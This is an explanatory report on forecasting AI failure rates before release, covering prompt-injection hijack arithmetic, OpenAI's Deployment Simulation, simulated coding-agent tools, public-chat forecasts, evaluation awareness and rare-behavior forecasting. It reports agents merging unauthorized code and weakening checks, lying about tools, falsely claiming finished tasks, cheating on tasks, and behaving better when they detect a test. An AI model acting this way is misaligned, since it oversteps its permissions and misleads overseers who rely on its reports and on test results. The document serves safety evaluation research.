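Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent runs 10 million sessions and one in 100,000 includes an attack, for a total of 100 attacks. The developer should expect 60 hijacks if 60% of the attacks succeed, but an average of 0.5, and quite possibly none, if 0.5% succeed. The table shows how these figures change if attacks are more or less common.

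| Sessions that meet an attack | Expected hijacks at 0.5% success | Expected hijacks at 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 6,000 |

Both success rates resemble published results for Claude models. Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the 2026 indirect injection competition, which counted every failed draft as an attempt. Rehberger's finished attack on Claude Code succeeded in at least 60% of his runs. A red-team report can't show which of these is closer to what criminals will send, so anyone making a forecast has to judge that separately.

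Red teaming measures only the success rate. The share of sessions that include an attack has to come from logs or scans, which have produced rough figures for public web pages and none for private inboxes. The damage from each hijack depends on what the agent can do. If only a tenth of the agents in the example can make payments, about six of the 60 hijacks could cost someone money directly. Testers fix an agent's permissions in advance, but users set permissions themselves and may grant far more.

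Criminals who find an attack that works will presumably send more of it, so an agent that is easy to hijack will probably meet more attacks. A forecast that multiplies a new model's success rate by last year's exposure to attacks could therefore be far too low.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their competition's rates as measures of security in real deployments. But they also argue that low rates matter at scale, because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Both points are reasonable, although not every input is an attack. If an agent reads 1,000 outside items a day and one in 100,000 is hostile, it meets an attack about every 100 days. At a 0.5% success rate, it would be hijacked about once in 55 years. That rate could reasonably reassure a single user but alarm the developer of a million such agents, which together would be hijacked about 50 times a day.

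### Which agent is safer, and how agents fail

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether agents with higher red-team success rates go on to have more incidents. Kaur compares this to medicine, where researchers often measure something convenient, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as strokes. The convenient measure supports a claim about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. By that standard, nobody has yet validated the attack success rate as a predictor of incidents with agents.

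Incident counts alone would not show whether red-team results predict failures in everyday use. If attacks succeeded half as often against agent A as against agent B, but A faced ten times as many because it was more popular, A would have five times as many hijacks despite being harder to hijack. A useful study would also need the number of attacks each agent faced.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behavior. It cites a study in which error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones, and a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. These studies give some reason for caution about using red-team results to predict everyday failures, but they concern mistakes rather than attacks,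 so they don't show that red-team rankings are wrong.

Red teaming is better suited to predicting which kinds of failure can happen than how often they will. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use it as an "existence proof", to produce examples of bad behavior and uncover unforeseen problems, without measuring how common they are. For example, a single successful attack shows that an agent can leak a file, and the developer can act on that without knowing how often it would happen.

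Red teamers look for failures that an attacker could cause, but many failures need no attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied real coding sessions, including a public collection, SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened checks on its work without permission, for example by merging code that nobody had authorized. In sessions from Zhang's organization, Transluce, the rate was 0.0%. The two groups used different models for different work, so even a rate measured in real use may not apply to other users.

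### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has made the most direct attempt to predict failure rates before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take real conversations with an existing model, replace its latest reply with one from the new model, and count how often the new replies break the rules.

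Suppose someone has exchanged three messages with GPT-5.2 and then asks it to look something up. The researchers cut the conversation off after that request and have the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for each kind of misbehavior. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain a particular failure, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. An automated audit also searches the replies for new kinds of failure, which the researchers can add before they finalize the forecasts. After release, they apply the same graders to GPT-5.4's real conversations.

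The study covers about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half come from the two weeks of GPT-5.4 conversations that Williams and colleagues used to check their forecasts. All of the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, outside developers' use of the models, and conversations with file attachments, so it leaves out many of the settings in which an agent would have access to a company's email and files.

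The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. They publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. The published comparison uses a second set, registered on April 20 after they had made the simulation more realistic. The model was out by then, but no one on the team looked at the results until the next day. They applied the method to three earlier releases in retrospect.

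### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

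Three of Challenging Prompts' six wrong predictions involved extremist content. No model produced any in that test, so the score was always zero and couldn't predict a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times, a much smaller lead than across all the cases.

A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. A developer can see when the simulation forecasts a large change, so its accuracy in those cases is probably the fairest guide to how far a developer could trust it. Going by the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10.

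Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio, so a forecast of 10 is off by a factor of two whether the real rate is 5 or 20. The typical error was a factor of 1.75. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
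| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

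Overall, the simulation predicted no better than the assumption that nothing will change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. These included eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the nine whose rates changed less, as expected, since a forecast of no change does well when little changes.

The overall result depends heavily on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If a failure occurs K times in N replies and the forecast was p, the score is:

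−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. Common failures affect the total most, and by the published figures, the simulation would have had the better total score without the invented-facts category, which it forecast poorly. I wouldn't conclude much from the overall result in either direction.

The simulation gave a better estimate than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of prohibited content in GPT-5.4. Its average advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmation.

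### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from real use. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software producing the replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. Red teamers who test a model in their own harness have the same problem, and they usually have no real conversations to check their results against.

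The same model's failure rates in use also changed from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehavior, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, a model doesn't have a single fixed failure rate that a test could measure.

There was only one new kind of failure for the automated audit to find, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have revealed it before release. In about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers found no new kinds of failure. A failure that occurred in 0.003% of conversations would have appeared about 20 times in that sample. The researchers assume that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times, but a single past success is weak evidence for that.

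OpenAI now uses the method routinely. Its GPT-5.5 system card includes estimates based on representative conversations alongside results for challenging prompts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cautions that error rates on the challenging prompts don't represent average use. *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists Deployment Simulation among the company's current methods.

Outsiders can't repeat the study without OpenAI's logs, but some of the company's other tests may get an independent review. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a November 2026 agreement for Transluce's staff to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

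### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, so it could return the original result whenever the new agent made the same call. They also gave it a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services.

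To check how realistic the simulated sessions were, the researchers showed a judging model one real and one simulated session, both continuing from the same point, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the sessions looked real to one model, GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave failure rates similar to the real ones, which is better evidence. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but didn't publish a comparison with its behavior after release. So it isn't yet clear whether the method can predict how a new agent will behave.

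The simulator probably works best when the new agent does roughly what the old one did, but a hijacked agent does something else. If the old agent ignored a planted instruction and the new one obeys it, the original session has no record of what happens next, so the simulator has to invent it.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers without access to private logs can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The resulting estimates of failure rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. When the WildChat results were used to predict which of two models would have less of a particular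 failure in real use, the prediction was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models, and 95% of its forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use, even though the people who wrote those conversations had never used that model.

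The forecasts were worst for the failures most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misaligned behavior, since the eight include these six. They probably calculated the two averages differently, and a few very large errors may account for the higher figure. Either way, WildChat's mostly short conversations are a poor substitute for agents' work.

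Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies and compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings matched on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may mean that rankings from artificial tests hold in ordinary conversations, but newer models tended to do better on both, which would produce agreement even if the methods measured different things. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another explanation, that common failures such as made-up facts may largely determine Petri's scores too.

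### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead because the model behaves differently in it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They showed each full conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the conversation was real or a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in a test of its alignment and, separately, for thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

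| Source of the conversations | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | Reasoned about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

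Tests for scheming check whether a model pursues hidden goals, and tests for reward hacking check whether it gets a good score without properly doing the task. The copies mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. They mislabeled 5.38% of real conversations, often ones in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Identifying a test when asked is different from reasoning about it unprompted. The copies labeled almost every AIME problem as a test, but grading hardly ever came up in the model's reasoning while it solved one. Identifying a test would also be harmless if the model behaved the same way regardless, a property Cheema calls evaluation invariance.

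Models don't always behave the same way in tests as in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six OpenAI models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose had a substantial one, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

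Other results suggest that tests make models look safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. The result may still be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behavior and that adding it reduced such behavior.

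None of these experiments measured resistance to planted instructions. A mock website or an invented inbox probably gives an agent plenty of clues that it is being tested, but the clues won't necessarily make it more suspicious of a strange email. An agent that thinks the test is about following instructions thoroughly may obey an email that it would have ignored in real use. Testers could learn more by recording what the agent thought the test was for, not just whether it noticed a test.

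### Why the forecasts don't cover hijacking

Deployment Simulation mostly predicts ordinary misbehavior, and none of its 20 categories covers hijacking through planted text. Some of the prohibited content presumably came from users who had jailbroken the model, but the study has no separate count of those cases. It therefore doesn't show how well red teaming or the simulation predicts attacks on agents.

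The simulation replays conversations with the previous model, so the attacks in it are limited to those people wrote for that model. Once attackers adapt to the new model, a forecast that was accurate at release could be much too low.

Hijacks may also be too rare for the simulation to find. In the invented example at the start of this section, a 0.5% success rate means one hijack in every 20 million sessions. A replay of a million sessions would include about ten attacks and have a 5% chance of producing even one hijack. At a 60% success rate, it would produce about six hijacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. In its own summary of the method, OpenAI recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks.

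Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for that choice afterwards. A developer could apply this to hijacks by collecting the sessions in which an agent encountered hostile text and replaying only those with a new agent. Multiplying the attacks' success rate against the new agent by the share of sessions that contain such text would give a forecast of the hijack rate across all sessions. The developer would first have to find the hostile text, including attacks that the old agent had obeyed without anyone noticing.

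### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Kaur calculates that for failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 independent trials without a failure wouldn't halve the odds that a system is unsafe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing, rather than only whether it failed.

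*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it contains the harmful behavior. A request that is refused every time in a small test may still have a probability of one in 10,000. In a large set of requests, a few have much higher probabilities than the rest, and the highest probability rises fairly regularly as the set grows. If p is the highest probability among n requests, −log p falls by roughly the same proportion each time n increases tenfold.

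The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The tester measures the first two rows and finds that −log p fell by a third. The tester then calculates the other two rows by assuming that it keeps falling by a third.

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

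Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried this mainly on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. Across their experiments on this question, the method underestimated the real value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

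Small chances of a harmful answer add up across different requests, as they do over repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single request was a reliable jailbreak, so a tester who looked only for the best attack could miss the risk.

The method has not been tested on hijacked agents and would be difficult to apply to them. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a specific text, which takes one quick computation. A hijack can involve a long series of tool calls, so a tester might have to run each attack hundreds of times. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. For planted instructions, testers would need a representative sample of what attackers will write, and nobody has one before release.

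Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the requests people actually send. The forecasts would then include new kinds of attack as they appeared, and the developer could treat a rise in the highest probabilities as a warning before an attack succeeded.
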